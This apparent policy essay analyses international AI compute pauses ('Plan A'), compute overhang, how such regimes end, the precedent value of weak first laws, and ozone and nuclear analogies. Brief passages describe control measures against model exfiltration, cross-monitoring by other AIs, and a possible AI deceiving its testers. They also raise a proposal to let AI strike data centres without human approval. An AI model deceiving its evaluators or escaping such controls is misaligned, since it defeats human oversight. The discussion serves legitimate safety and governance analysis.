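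This estimate depends heavily on slowing research. Under the catch-up formula, a project with 1/400 of the compute needed for a dangerous run takes ten years to catch up only if algorithms improve about 1.8-fold a year. At the usual estimate of threefold, a ten-year delay would require a run that needs about 59,000 times the project's compute. So the decade is plausible if Plan A's limits slow research enough, but doubtful otherwise. Inspection gives some further protection. Members of the team see around a 10 per cent chance that a covert project would build AI matching top human experts undetected before 2040. They think the deal has about a 50 per cent chance of dissolving or badly weakening by then.

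The claim of 15 to 30 years for Plan A*, which relies on scarce chips to slow research, has less support. It is one commenter's judgement in the *AI 2040* discussion, made without a model and only for "many" possible worlds. Larsen (2026) says in *Plan A*, a follow-up to the scenario, that nobody has publicly worked through any rival plan in nearly as much depth, so the longer estimate may have had less scrutiny.

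Alexander made a rough check in *Pause For Thought*, an Astral Codex Ten review of a 2023 debate about pausing AI. A forecasting tool gave 2040 as the date of the singularity (the point at which AI transforms the world beyond prediction). When he changed the settings to severely restrict everyone's compute, the latest date he could get was 2070. Even these drastic assumptions added at most 30 years, so the top of the commenter's range looks more like an upper limit than a likely result.

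A country or company acting alone could gain much less time. Alexander calls one version a "surgical pause", in which the leader stops just before AI becomes dangerous and waits for slightly less time than its rivals need to catch up. If the United States leads by about eight months, the figure given in the critical essay, such a pause would gain it less than eight months. The leader would also have to know how far ahead it was and when AI was about to become dangerous.

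### What people would do with the time

Plan A would have its human-level AI systems spend most of the decade on safety research. The first task would be to make these systems reliable enough that others could trust their later work. Since nobody could yet be sure they were trustworthy, their data centres would have connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor them and report anything suspicious to people. Researchers would also build deliberately misaligned systems to study how they behave.

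Using the time this way requires advanced models to study, which is an argument against stopping too early. Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause in the 2023 debate, said that safety research done before there were interesting AI systems had led the field into dead ends. But stopping late is also dangerous. One reader of *AI 2040* could not take seriously a story in which millions of human-level AIs exist for years and people still get to decide whether to hand over power. The reply was that if the safeguards could not contain such systems, governments should pause at a lower level of capability. Less capable systems would presumably do less useful research, though, so the pause might have to be longer.

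A second use is to improve institutions. David Manheim, another participant in the 2023 debate, proposed pausing until governments had set up an agency to test new models, much as the US Food and Drug Administration tests drugs. That might take only a few years. One commenter on Plan A imagined a much larger change, with the great powers becoming as friendly as the former enemies France and Germany have become over the past hundred years, but none of the estimates above comes close to a century.

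Human intelligence enhancement would also take longer than most of these regimes could last. Its supporters argue that people are not yet clever or wise enough to build superintelligence safely, and that a long pause should produce people who are. One supporter imagined raising the whole population's IQ by three standard deviations, or 45 points. A Plan A author answered that this would take at least about 40 years, even if everything moved very quickly. The author also doubted that cleverer people would be more cautious, since many of the people racing to build superintelligence are already very intelligent.

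A participant who works on enhancement thought that editing embryos was quite likely to work within two decades, but that enhancing adults was much harder. Children born in the mid-2040s would not be experienced researchers until about 2070. Enhancement would therefore help only under the longest delays anyone has proposed, while research with closely watched models could at least begin within Plan A's decade.

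### What the waiting costs

Delay also leaves people exposed for longer to dangers that AI might help to remove, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. In 2023 Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 per cent. He thought that without AI there was a more than 50 per cent chance that people would be dead or their societies in steep decline within a century.

Suppose the second figure is exactly 50 per cent and the danger is spread evenly over the century. A delay of $T$ years breaks even if it reduces the risk from AI from 20 per cent to $p$, where

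$$0.5^{T/100}(1-p) = 0.8.$$

A ten-year delay has to reduce the AI risk to about 14 per cent, and a 30-year delay has to reduce it to about 1.5 per cent. The 30-year figure is a lot to expect of any research programme.

The calculation overstates the harm of delay. Alexander expected the other dangers to take a few generations to become critical, so the early years should be less dangerous than the later ones. His 50 per cent estimate also includes social decline, which is not as bad as extinction. And under Plan A people would use powerful AI throughout the 2030s, so they would get some of its protection while they waited. Alexander concludes that the other dangers are a reason to prefer a delay of decades to one of centuries. They also mean that advocates of a long pause have to show that its later years would still be productive.

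### Compute overhang

The third premise, that the end of the regime leaves nobody worse off, faces a well-known objection. If a rule stops developers from training larger models while factories keep making chips and researchers keep developing new methods, unused chips and methods build up, which is called a compute overhang. When the rule ends, developers can use all of them at once, and progress that would have taken years happens in one jump.

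A simple model shows when this cancels the gain. Suppose a dangerous system is $T_0$ years away when a pause begins, and the pause lasts $P$ years. Let $f$ be the share of normal progress in chips and methods that continues out of use, and $s$ the shortest time in which anyone could train the system after the pause. The delay gained is then

$$P - \min(fP,\; T_0 - s).$$

With $T_0$ at three years and $s$ at six months, the results are as follows.

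| Progress that continues during the pause | Gain from a 2-year pause | Gain from a 5-year pause | Gain from a 10-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| Half | 1 year | 2.5 years | 7.5 years |
| All | 0 | 2.5 years | 7.5 years |

If progress continues at full speed, the overhang cancels the delay from the two-year pause, and the dangerous system arrives on the same day as it would have without the pause. The overhang takes only 2.5 years off the delay from the ten-year pause, because the jump can't bring forward more progress than was left to make.

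The value of $f$ depends on what the rule covers. If the compute in the largest training runs normally grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, chips account for about 56 per cent of progress on a logarithmic scale. A regime that stopped all research but let chips accumulate at the usual rate would have an $f$ of about 0.56. One that froze the number of chips but did not restrict research would have an $f$ of 0.44, or less if scarce chips also slowed the research.

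The best-known proposal for a short pause was a 2023 open letter in which thousands of people asked AI companies to stop training their largest models for six months. According to Astral Codex Ten, the organisers of a debate that year could not find anyone to defend it. Most people thought the companies would need at least six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway.

Even when a long pause preserves most of the years it gained, the jump in capability when it ends can be dangerous. Gradual progress lets developers find faults in a weaker system before they build a stronger one. In the bottom row of the table, a six-month training run replaces 2.5 years of these gradual steps, and after a ten-year pause developers would have the means to go far beyond the first dangerous system.

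### If the deal breaks down with the chips still there

Plan A would deliberately create an overhang. Its designers prefer AI to improve through more compute, because larger models that reason in readable text are probably safer than smaller ones built with unfamiliar methods. Davidson calls the extra chips "dry tinder" and quantifies the danger in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. Compute would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. The Plan A team itself estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast.

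If the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion would therefore run 25 times as fast as in 2030, and in 2040 about 600 times as fast. An explosion that would have lasted a year would take two weeks in 2033 and perhaps a single day in 2040. The 2040 figure is very uncertain because it extrapolates a rule of thumb across a 10,000-fold increase in compute, but even two weeks leaves almost no time to react. Governments would also have a list of published methods they had judged too dangerous to use, and a country that broke the deal could adopt all of them at once.

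How much this matters depends on how dangerous the world would be without the regime. Let $p_0$ be the risk of catastrophe with no regime, $p_1$ the risk if the regime reaches its planned end, and $p_c$ the risk if it collapses first. The regime lowers the overall risk only if the chance of collapse is below

$$\frac{p_0 - p_1}{p_c - p_1}.$$

For a pessimist who puts these risks at 70, 20 and 90 per cent, the regime is worthwhile unless the chance of collapse exceeds 71 per cent. An optimist who puts them at 10, 2 and 40 per cent should reject it if that chance exceeds 21 per cent. These risk figures are invented, but the team estimates a 50 per cent chance that the deal dissolves or badly weakens, which falls between the two limits. Davidson similarly argues that dry tinder adds little to a danger that was nearly certain and a lot to one that was small. A late collapse might be less harmful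 than this suggests, since the safety research done before it would not disappear.

Plan A addresses this by making the build-up reversible. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists this among the plan's four principles. If the deal fails, the parties would destroy the compute built since the deal began. American data centres would stand in places such as Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones in places such as Canada. The chips would also stop working without regular coded messages from the other side.

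Davidson doubts that a government would carry out the threat. It would have to detect the violation and act within days, and it would lose its own data centres in return. To prevent a quick recovery, both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robot industries, which by then might be most of the physical economy. China would have a particular reason to hesitate, because if only the older chips that each country keeps in storage survived, its compute would fall from about half of America's to a tenth. One remedy Davidson suggests is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but it would also let a false alarm destroy much of the world economy.

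The other remedy is to reverse the order by freezing the number of chips first and letting software improve slowly. Davidson leans towards this because governments could easily add chips later if software proved hard to control, but would be very reluctant to destroy chips that people had come to depend on. The drawback is that better software leaks to covert projects, which chips mostly do not. Developers could reduce the leakage by favouring methods that work only at large scale or only on specialised chips. On present evidence the choice is close, as Davidson acknowledges. But Davidson's argument for keeping options open seems right for the first few years, when governments would know least about whether they could detect violations or enforce the deal.

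### Three ways for a regime to end

The simplest exit is a fixed date. Everyone knows the rule in advance, and nobody has to judge whether AI has become safe. But the date has no connection with the state of safety research. Companies can also stockpile chips and prepare training runs for the day the controls end, which pushes $f$ towards one. Opponents can attack the agreement for expiring, as President Trump did with the Iran deal.

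Both global proposals would end the regime when researchers have shown that AI is safe, which ties the regime to its purpose. The difficulty is who decides that this has happened, and on what evidence. The critical essay on *AI 2040* objects that Plan A has no decision procedure, and the same gap affects the decision to end the controls. If both governments have to agree, either can keep the limits in place for ever, but if one can act alone, it may declare success too early. A sufficiently capable AI might also deceive the people testing it.

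Matthew Barnett warned in the 2023 debate that a pause with an open-ended condition might never end. He pointed to supposedly temporary moratoria that became permanent, including those on above-ground nuclear tests and some kinds of genetic engineering. Belrose expected the question of when to lift a pause to become a culture war, almost unconnected with the state of the research. A schedule of smaller steps, such as Plan A's rising capability ceiling, would help with both problems, because each increase tests the safeguards and reduces the overhang before the final decision.

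Plan A ends with governments handing over to AI systems they trust, rather than with a return to unregulated development. Alexander notes that those systems could then take until 2100 to prepare for superintelligence, if they judged it necessary, because human rivals could no longer break the agreement. This solves the problem of treaty collapse only if the governments are right that the systems are aligned, which makes the handover the riskiest moment in the plan.

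The last possibility is that the regime lapses by accident, after an election, a war or a quarrel over inspections. The whole overhang would then be available to whoever moves first, without anyone having confirmed that AI is safe. Designers can't choose when this happens, only what it leaves behind. If the regime had dismantled the supply chain, rebuilding it would take 10 to 20 years, by the estimate of that approach's proponent. If it had frozen the number of chips, there would be fewer to fight over. Plan A would leave the most chips, so it depends most on its threat to destroy them.

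### Critics who think the controls are the greater danger

Some critics think severe controls could themselves cause a catastrophe. Whoever ran a worldwide system for controlling compute would have great power, and might use it to make authoritarian rule permanent. These critics think this could be worse than the risks from AI, especially if democracy is already weakening when the system begins.

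Alexander thought it silly to worry about a world dictatorship, because global treaties usually fail by going unsigned or by not working. He also admitted that bans can be more effective than anyone expects, and suggested that people a century ago would not have believed California could in effect ban building houses. His point about failure fairly describes most treaties, but the controls that buy the most time would be the ones that worked. The buying-time argument also tends to leave out drawbacks that outlast the regime. A government could keep the inspectors, the records and the power to switch off computers long after the agreement ended.

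War is another risk. Belrose predicted that countries inside a pause would become hostile to those outside and might attack them before their research got too far. A regime that began with the United States and China would remove the most dangerous such conflict, a war between those two, but its members might still be tempted to bomb a smaller country. Davidson raises a different risk, which is that Plan A would bring China close to the United States in both chips and algorithms. If the deal then collapsed into a race, China might win, and this could produce a single global dictator. Davidson still judges that Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises this risk.

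### Critics who want a permanent ban

Other critics object that temporary limits only postpone the disaster. One commenter on *AI 2040* put the chance of extinction or loss of human control at 98 per cent if the major laboratories keep advancing much as they do now. The commenter thought that regulating the research while letting it continue would do almost nothing, and wanted governments to dissolve the laboratories and make it illegal to fund AI research or to train or work as an AI researcher.

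If the risk is that high and nothing done during a pause would lower it, then the second premise fails, and ending the controls as planned would lead to disaster. Delay would still have some value, because billions of people would live through the extra years. The commenter accepted this and supported any delay, hoping that something unforeseen would help.

A permanent ban would also have to overcome every problem that limits a temporary one. Most participants in the 2023 debate agreed that a pause could not last forever, since governments would eventually have to restrict ordinary computing more and more severely. Banning research as well as hardware would slow this tightening, but the ban would have to keep working for centuries, through every change of government in every country able to make chips.

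Some of those who want the longest bans are in practice asking for controls that end later. The participant who argued for human enhancement questioned whether anyone should aim to build superintelligence within a few decades, and preferred to leave most such questions to wiser people in the future. That is still an argument for delay, and it requires controls that last at least until those people have grown up.

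## What precedent value is and how the argument for it runs

A control that lapses after a few years can still affect the laws that follow it. Precedent value is the change that a measure adopted or seriously proposed now makes to the chance and quality of later measures, apart from its direct effect. If $p$ is the chance that lawmakers adopt a later measure, and $q$ is the good it does if they adopt it, then

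$$\text{precedent value} = p_1 q_1 - p_0 q_0,$$

where 1 stands for the world with the first measure and 0 for the world without it.

A first law can make a later regime more likely but worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without a first law there is a 20 per cent chance of a later regime worth 100 units. With the first law, the chance rises to 30 per cent, but the regime is worth only 60 because its drafters copy a weak model. The expected value falls from 20 units to 18, so the precedent value is negative, which is what lock-in means.

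The definition of precedent value excludes time gained through delay. A chip control that delays dangerous training by two years also gives legislators two more years to act, but that benefit is already part of the argument for buying time.

Precedent value is hard to prove because nobody can observe what would have happened without the first measure. In 1993 an official of Princeton's health commission denied that a measure on cigarette machines was a slippery slope towards banning smoking in public places. In 2000 the commission banned smoking in restaurants, taverns and other public places. The first measure may have helped bring about the second, or public opinion about smoking may have produced both.

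### Ideas that resemble it

A law's precedent value is only its influence on later laws. No legislature has to follow its own past laws the way a court has to follow binding precedent.

Option value is the benefit of being able to decide later, with better information. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, recommend that governments avoid heavy regulation of AI for now while spending freely on the staff, information and legal powers to regulate it well later. An agency built on that advice would probably have precedent value too. But a law can make strict rules more likely while taking options away. For example, a statutory compute cap that tightened automatically every year would be hard for lawmakers to drop if AI turned out to be safer than they feared.

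The concept closest to precedent value is the slippery slope. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the legal scholar Volokh (2003) defines it as any case in which decision A, which you might like, makes it materially more likely that other people will bring about decision B, which you oppose. For someone who wants B, the same effect is precedent value. One of his examples is gun registration, which could make confiscation easier because the police would know which houses to search. A chip register would likewise make a later cap on compute easier to enforce.

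Volokh thinks it can be rational to oppose a modest proposal, even one that is good in itself, because its backers are known to want a drastic one. Campaigners who praise a chip register as a first step towards halting AI therefore give chip companies a reason to oppose the register. Volokh suggests bundling measures so that each side wins something, which for chips might mean pairing location checks with faster export licences.

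A measure can gain precedent value by shifting the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians regard as acceptable. It can also gain it without changing anyone's opinion, as when a register makes a later law work better. Events other than laws, such as accidents, can also shift the window.

### Four hard cases

A law can have precedent value even if it has no direct effect. Volokh recounts in *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* that the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who wanted to disarm the American public, called the ban on assault weapons "purely symbolic" but defended it because it would accustom people to stricter control. If Krauthammer was right, all of the ban's value was precedent value. According to Volokh, this could work because people often assume that a rule exists for good reasons, and then accept other proposals that rest on the same reasons. But they go by the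 reasons they perceive, so if voters see chip controls as a trade weapon against China, the controls may do little to persuade them that AI itself needs limits.

As precedent, a law that nobody enforces is much like a detailed proposal. The AI Diffusion Rule left later officials a set of country tiers and chip allowances to borrow from, but no evidence of how companies would have evaded them. It also annoyed allied governments, so its precedent value could be negative.

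A law that is soon repealed may leave more behind, such as officials who have handled real reports from developers. But its repeal also shows the next sponsor how strong the opposition is. The definition of precedent value includes both effects, and for Executive Order 14110, one may well help later laws while the other hinders them.

A failed bill can have precedent value if it was serious, meaning detailed enough for a government to act on. The MIRI draft is serious in this sense, unlike a slogan about banning data centres. Critics said an early draft of SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risk, was vague about when an AI system had caused a disaster, so its sponsors narrowed the wording. Later drafters could start from the improved text even though the bill never became law. A defeat can also do harm by making a movement look weak.

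### How a first measure could help later ones

Political scientists call these effects policy feedback. Pierson's review of the field, *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993), identified two main routes. Policies give people resources and incentives, and they also affect how people understand a problem. Pierson complained that scholars had collected persuasive examples without finding out how common the effects were. *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics*, by Jacobs and Mettler, reports that more recent studies find feedback does not always occur and varies in form. The five mechanisms below therefore sometimes follow a first law, but not always.

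The simplest way a first law helps later ones is by giving drafters tested legal definitions. Critics can improve a bill's wording, but only a rule in force shows how companies will get around it. The Commerce Department learned this when Nvidia designed the A800 to fit within its export limits. Lawmakers also tend to reuse what they know. Pierson cites Hugh Heclo's finding that once British and Swedish officials had used social insurance for one risk to people's incomes, they came to see it as the natural answer to others. The same habit would spread a bad definition as easily as a good one.

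A first law can also create an agency with staff and data. When the Depression came, Sweden already had offices that ran public works, which helped it adopt a job-creation programme. Britain had offices that paid unemployment benefit, and found it easier to pay more benefit. How much an agency helps a later law therefore depends on whether it has the right skills. One that had spent years counting chips and visiting data centres could help enforce a compute cap, while one that had only read companies' safety plans would have to start almost from nothing. Pierson expects this mechanism to matter mainly where new rules need intrusive and complex oversight, and chip inspection fits that description. An agency that tests models or protects whistleblowers might also uncover dangerous behaviour that persuades politicians to go further.

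Firms that have already paid to comply have less reason to resist. Pierson's main example is American Social Security, in which today's workers pay for today's pensioners. Switching to private savings would make one generation pay twice, for its parents' retirement and for its own, so President Reagan could not seriously attempt it. If Nvidia had redesigned its chips to confirm their location, keeping that requirement would add little to its costs, and it might want the law to bind its competitors too. But sunk costs also discourage a change to something better. Pierson draws a comparison with the QWERTY keyboard. Typists and manufacturers had already settled on it, so it survived when more efficient layouts appeared. Similarly, a chipmaker that had paid for location checks might fight a later demand for on-chip metering.

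Some laws create supporters with a stake in them. After Congress first made pensions for Civil War veterans more generous, the veterans organised and demanded more. Volokh, in *Political Power Slippery Slopes*, imagines a government that legalises marijuana but not its advertising, and then faces a multibillion-dollar industry that wants to advertise. A chip law might create auditors and makers of verification equipment who would lobby for stricter checks. It would also provoke opponents. American regulations of the early 1970s covered so many industries at once that executives began to see their common interests and formed or revived organisations such as the Business Roundtable to defend them. Pierson thinks such effects are greatest where interest groups are not yet well established. Groups that campaign for AI safety are fairly young, but chip and cloud companies are already powerful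 lobbies, so a first law might mobilise more opposition than support.

The last mechanism is having a plan ready when a crisis comes. The economist Milton Friedman wrote in 1982 that only a crisis produces real change, and that "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around" (quoted in *milton friedman on the import of crises*, 2023). He thought his task was to keep alternatives alive until the politically impossible became inevitable.

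The political scientist John Kingdon gave a fuller account in 1984. In his model, problems, proposals and political conditions develop largely separately, and major change becomes possible when the three come together. Specialists prepare for that moment by "softening up" the people who matter. They float ideas, introduce bills, make speeches, then amend their proposals and float them again, according to a passage reproduced in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can*. This work is slow while public attention shifts quickly, and Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) note that most windows of opportunity for major change close before anyone can use them. The strongest proposals are thoroughly worked out, technically viable and easy to implement, according to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026).

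According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project released Plan A in Friedman's spirit, and also as a minimum standard for other proposals. When a politician proposes something else, voters can ask whether it would lead to an outcome as good. The plan can serve this purpose even if nobody enacts it or likes it.

| Mechanism | Is a serious proposal enough? | What remains after repeal |
|---|---|---|
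| Tested definitions | Partly; critics improve the wording, but evasion appears only under a real rule | The text, and a record of how firms got round it |
| Agency with staff and data | No | Experienced people, if another office hires them, and ageing records |
| Firms that have paid to comply | Rarely; a few may prepare early if they expect the law to pass | Equipment and chip designs, until firms replace them |
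| Supporters with a stake | Partly; a campaign recruits activists, but a law can give people a livelihood | Organisations, minus those that depended on the rule for income |
| A plan ready for a crisis | Yes | All of it |

Hardware regulation depends heavily on the mechanisms that work only once a law has been enacted. A government in a crisis could adopt a well-drafted treaty within weeks, but it could not train inspectors or compile an accurate register of old chips in that time.

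### The argument and its weak points

The argument that a flawed first law is worth passing for the sake of later ones has five premises:

1. The first law builds something that later laws will need.
2. What it builds survives until lawmakers need it.
3. Later lawmakers build on it, and don't treat the matter as settled.
4. Its faults do not discredit the cause.
5. Enough time remains for the later laws to matter.

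In *A Moving Target*, an essay from mid-2025, Leicht doubts that anyone knows what later laws will need. Leicht argues that drafters of the European Union's AI Act first aimed at finished systems, then added thresholds for training compute when general-purpose models appeared. Developers then began to improve results by using more compute when a model answers, which those thresholds don't measure. Another essay in Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, makes a similar point about laws meant to be technology-neutral. The US Copyright Act of 1976 covers works in any medium "now known or later developed", but courts still struggle to apply it to AI.

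Leicht makes an exception for transparency rules and for building up the government's own capacity, which are useful whatever form AI takes. A chip register seems to belong in the same group. Leicht notes that the best chips suit almost every kind of AI, so knowing who owns a cluster reveals little about the next method. Because the chips are so general, the register would also stay useful if a new method made a training threshold obsolete. A method that needed very few chips would defeat both the register and the threshold.

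A first law's survival is doubtful wherever governments alternate. Labour and Conservative governments kept changing Britain's pension system in the 1960s and 1970s, so the country never built up a mature public scheme tied to earnings, and Margaret Thatcher could shift provision towards private pensions in a way that Ronald Reagan could not in the United States. American chip policy has looked more like British pension policy. But Winter and Bullock warn that regulatory regimes are usually harder to change than people expect, and the ban on selling China the most advanced chips has outlasted a change of president. A first law also need not survive whole, because later lawmakers can still copy a repealed text. The assumption of survival is weakest for registers and inspectors, which lose much of their use if a government neglects them for even a few years.

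Even a law that survives may satisfy lawmakers who would otherwise have done more. They can answer any later proposal by saying that rules already exist. Pierson notes that lock-in often ends conflict over an issue, because the alternatives no longer seem plausible. But campaigners rarely stop after a victory. Volokh observes that a successful movement has paid staff, volunteers and media contacts, and will probably look for a new proposal to support.

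How far lawmakers would build on a first law probably depends on how much the next law would change. Peter Hall, whose work Pierson discusses, distinguishes between changing a policy's settings, its instruments and its goals. Officials can often change settings and instruments on technical grounds, but changing goals involves a much wider political fight. For chips, lowering a performance threshold changes a setting, and adding location checks to export controls changes an instrument. Replacing a policy of denying chips to China with a joint Chinese-American cap would change the goal. Experience with export controls should therefore help lawmakers improve those controls much more than it would help them negotiate a treaty.

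The law's faults could also turn people against regulation in general. Pierson's clearest example is again the Civil War pensions. Middle-class reformers came to see them as a political patronage scandal, and their distaste helped hold back federal social spending until the New Deal of the 1930s. The same law created a lobby for its own expansion and a lasting argument against anything similar. Leicht fears that a premature AI law could "calcify misguided barriers" and use up political capital.

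In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, Salib (2025) replies that critics of AI bills tend to raise complaints that would apply to any law: some terms are vague, enforcers are short of money, and small firms find compliance harder. Salib, who is sceptical of most AI regulation, was defending New York's RAISE Act, which asked developers spending at least $100 million on training to publish a safety plan and take appropriate precautions. A law that lets companies choose their precautions gives few people a strong reason to oppose it. This defence is weaker for hardware controls, because they can stop a sale or delay a data centre.

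The remaining doubt is whether there is time for later laws. Winter and Bullock say that recruiting experts, arranging secure testing and drafting flexible powers takes years. If superintelligence is only two or three years away, a first law may have no successors. Salib responds to the same worry by arguing that waiting for a perfect bill is itself a serious risk, since language models went from useless curiosities to elite programmers in four years. Both points are sound, so a short timeline strengthens the case for a law that is useful at once and weakens the case for one passed mainly for what it might lead to.

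### Weak law or strong law

Salib's essay compares a weak law with no law. In June 2025 no American state had a law aimed at catastrophic AI risk, and Salib expected none from a federal government hostile to the idea, so defeating a decent state bill would lead to a worse law or none. A single state law cannot create the patchwork of conflicting rules that opponents feared. Other states could copy it, and Congress could still override state laws if they began to conflict. California and New York have since passed transparency laws.

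This argument is a good answer to people who oppose a bill because they want a better one. It gives less reason to think that weak laws grow stronger, because states that copy a light rule spread it without strengthening it, and Congress can override good state laws as well as bad ones.

Some people who want a complete ban on building superintelligence compare a weak law with a strong one. They think weak laws do little to prevent extinction directly and that the evidence on whether small steps lead to large ones is inconclusive, so they would rather work on strong measures themselves. Many still endorse weak bills, because endorsing one takes little work and usually doesn't compete with anything stronger. Any ban would also require governments to know who has the necessary hardware, so some monitoring has to come first.

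Leicht thinks small requests make bad politics, because it is awkward to call AI the riskiest technology in history and then ask for a few minimal provisions, and because politicians who want to make an issue their own need a solution to offer. Leicht also observes that the range of politically feasible policies sometimes widens to include an attractive proposal. Campaigners can therefore publish an ambitious plan while supporting a modest bill, though they risk confusing people about what they want. The plan needs only readers to have an effect, while the bill can produce staff, data and compliance.

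### How often a first law has to help

Suppose that a law raises the chance of an adequate later regime by 3 percentage points when it helps, and lowers it by 2 when it backfires. These numbers are invented. If $h$ is the chance that it helps, and it otherwise backfires, the expected change is

$$3h - 2(1-h) = 5h - 2,$$

which is positive only if $h$ is above 40 per cent. For precedent alone, the law is worth passing if it helps more often than that. In general, for a gain of $a$ points and a loss of $b$, the threshold is $b/(a+b)$. If a backfire reduced the chance by 6 points instead of 2, the law would have to help two times in three.

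All five premises must hold for the law to help. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, all five would hold only 33 per cent of the time, which is below the threshold. But most failures would waste the law's influence without doing damage. A register that lapses, or that comes too late, leaves later lawmakers roughly where they started. The law mainly backfires if lawmakers treat the matter as settled or if its faults discredit the cause, and on the same assumptions at least one of these happens 36 per cent of the time. The expected change is then

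$$3 \times 0.33 - 2 \times 0.36 \approx 0.3$$

percentage points, a small gain. A sponsor who wanted to increase it could make the law easier to amend, so that nobody mistakes it for a final settlement, or limit the number of people it inconveniences.

In the simple version, the law has to help 40 per cent of the time, but direct benefits lower that threshold. If they were worth as much as a half-point increase in the chance of an adequate regime, the law would need to help only 30 per cent of the time. The threshold is higher when campaigning for the law displaces other useful work. If the same campaign could instead have raised that chance by one point through work on a stronger bill, the weak law would have to help 60 per cent of the time to be the better choice. An organisation that only has to sign a letter of support can use the 40 per cent figure, but one deciding where to put its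 staff for a year should use the higher one.

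## What ozone, nuclear and climate policy show about first steps

AI law is too young to show how often a weak first measure leads to a stronger one, so people who argue about precedent usually turn to older fields. The first ozone treaty required no cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals, but governments built on it until they had a near-total ban. They strengthened weak nuclear inspections only after inspectors had missed a secret weapons programme. The first binding climate treaty mostly broke down, although some of the laws it prompted grew stricter for years afterwards.

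### Ozone: from research to a ban

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. CFCs were then common in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foams. Governments responded to the warning in steps.

| Year | Agreement | What governments accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Vienna Convention | Cooperation on research and monitoring, with no binding cuts |
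| 1987 | Montreal Protocol | Industrial countries would halve their use of five CFCs by the late 1990s and freeze their use of three halons (chemicals for fighting fires) |
| 1990 | London changes | An end to CFCs and halons by 2000, controls on two more chemicals, and a fund to help poorer countries |
| 1992 | Copenhagen changes | An end to halons by 1994 and CFCs by 1996, and the first limits on HCFCs, which many firms used as a substitute |
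| 2016 | Kigali Amendment | Cuts of 80 to 85 per cent by the late 2040s in HFCs, another group of substitutes |

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to make the early cuts. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and together they have phased out nearly 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals that the protocol controls.

An unusual procedure made the cuts easy to tighten. A meeting of the members can speed up cuts in a chemical already on the list by passing an "adjustment", which binds all of them about six months after official notice. They must first seek consensus, but can fall back on a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both richer and poorer countries. Adding a chemical requires an amendment to the protocol, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Expert panels report at least every four years, so the members regularly have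 to consider whether to go further.

The prospect of regulation also changed what industry wanted. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980 but resumed in 1986, when international controls looked likely. In 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. A firm with a substitute to sell gains from a faster ban. But the treaty's first cuts also helped to entrench HFCs, substitutes that turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Governments took until 2016 to limit HFCs, though they could do so through the same treaty.

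Trade rules gave other countries a reason to join. Members had to stop importing CFCs, and later goods containing them, from non-members, so a country that stayed out lost export markets. China and India joined soon after the London meeting created the fund.

Some of this would probably have happened anyway. British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in May 1985, two months after the Vienna meeting, and researchers tied the hole firmly to CFCs only after governments had signed the Montreal Protocol. Governments wanted a ban because of that evidence, but the protocol helps explain how they agreed on one in under three years, since they already had the forum, the experts and the voting rule.

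Violations of a CFC ban are also easier to detect from abroad than a hidden data centre, because CFCs leave traces in the air of other countries. In 2018 scientists noticed from air samples that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, where the authorities then acted.

### Nuclear safeguards: a repair after a failure

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspection of all their nuclear material. The inspection rules that governments agreed in 1971 were narrower in practice, and IAEA inspectors mainly checked that declared material was still where it should be. West Germany, Japan and others with large nuclear industries had pressed for limits on inspectors' access, partly to protect commercial secrets.

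Inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main research centre, Tuwaitha, in the 1980s and accounted for its declared fuel. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they found a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha, close to the buildings that inspectors had been checking.

The IAEA's members then strengthened the system in stages. In 1992 they reaffirmed that the agency could demand a special inspection of an undeclared site, but North Korea refused one the following year. In 1995 they approved measures that needed no new legal authority, such as taking environmental samples inside declared facilities. The Additional Protocol of 1997 went furthest. A country that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, its nuclear research and its manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can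 visit a wider range of places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take samples there.

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty made this repair much easier, because by 1991 the IAEA had trained inspectors, years of records and agreements with most of the countries concerned. But nothing in the original system forced governments to fix a known weakness. Roger Richter, an inspector who had resigned from the IAEA, told the US Senate in 1981 that the agency could not be relied on to detect a weapons programme in Iraq. It took the Gulf War, and sixteen years from his testimony, for governments to agree on the Additional Protocol.

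The Additional Protocol, which allows closer nuclear inspection, is also an incomplete fix because it is voluntary. More than 140 countries have brought it into force, but Egypt and Syria have not, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021. The countries that most need closer inspection can therefore decline it, whereas adjustments to the ozone treaty bind even reluctant members.

Undeclared data centres would be a similar weak point for chip inspectors. Governments could learn from the failure in Iraq in time because the war exposed its programme before it had built a bomb. With AI, the lesson would come too late if the first sign of a covert project were an uncontrollable system.

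### Kyoto and Paris

Climate diplomacy began much as ozone diplomacy had. The 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change set up reporting and regular meetings but set no binding emissions cuts. In the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, industrial countries accepted targets for 2008 to 2012 that averaged about 5 per cent below their 1990 emissions, while developing countries accepted no targets.

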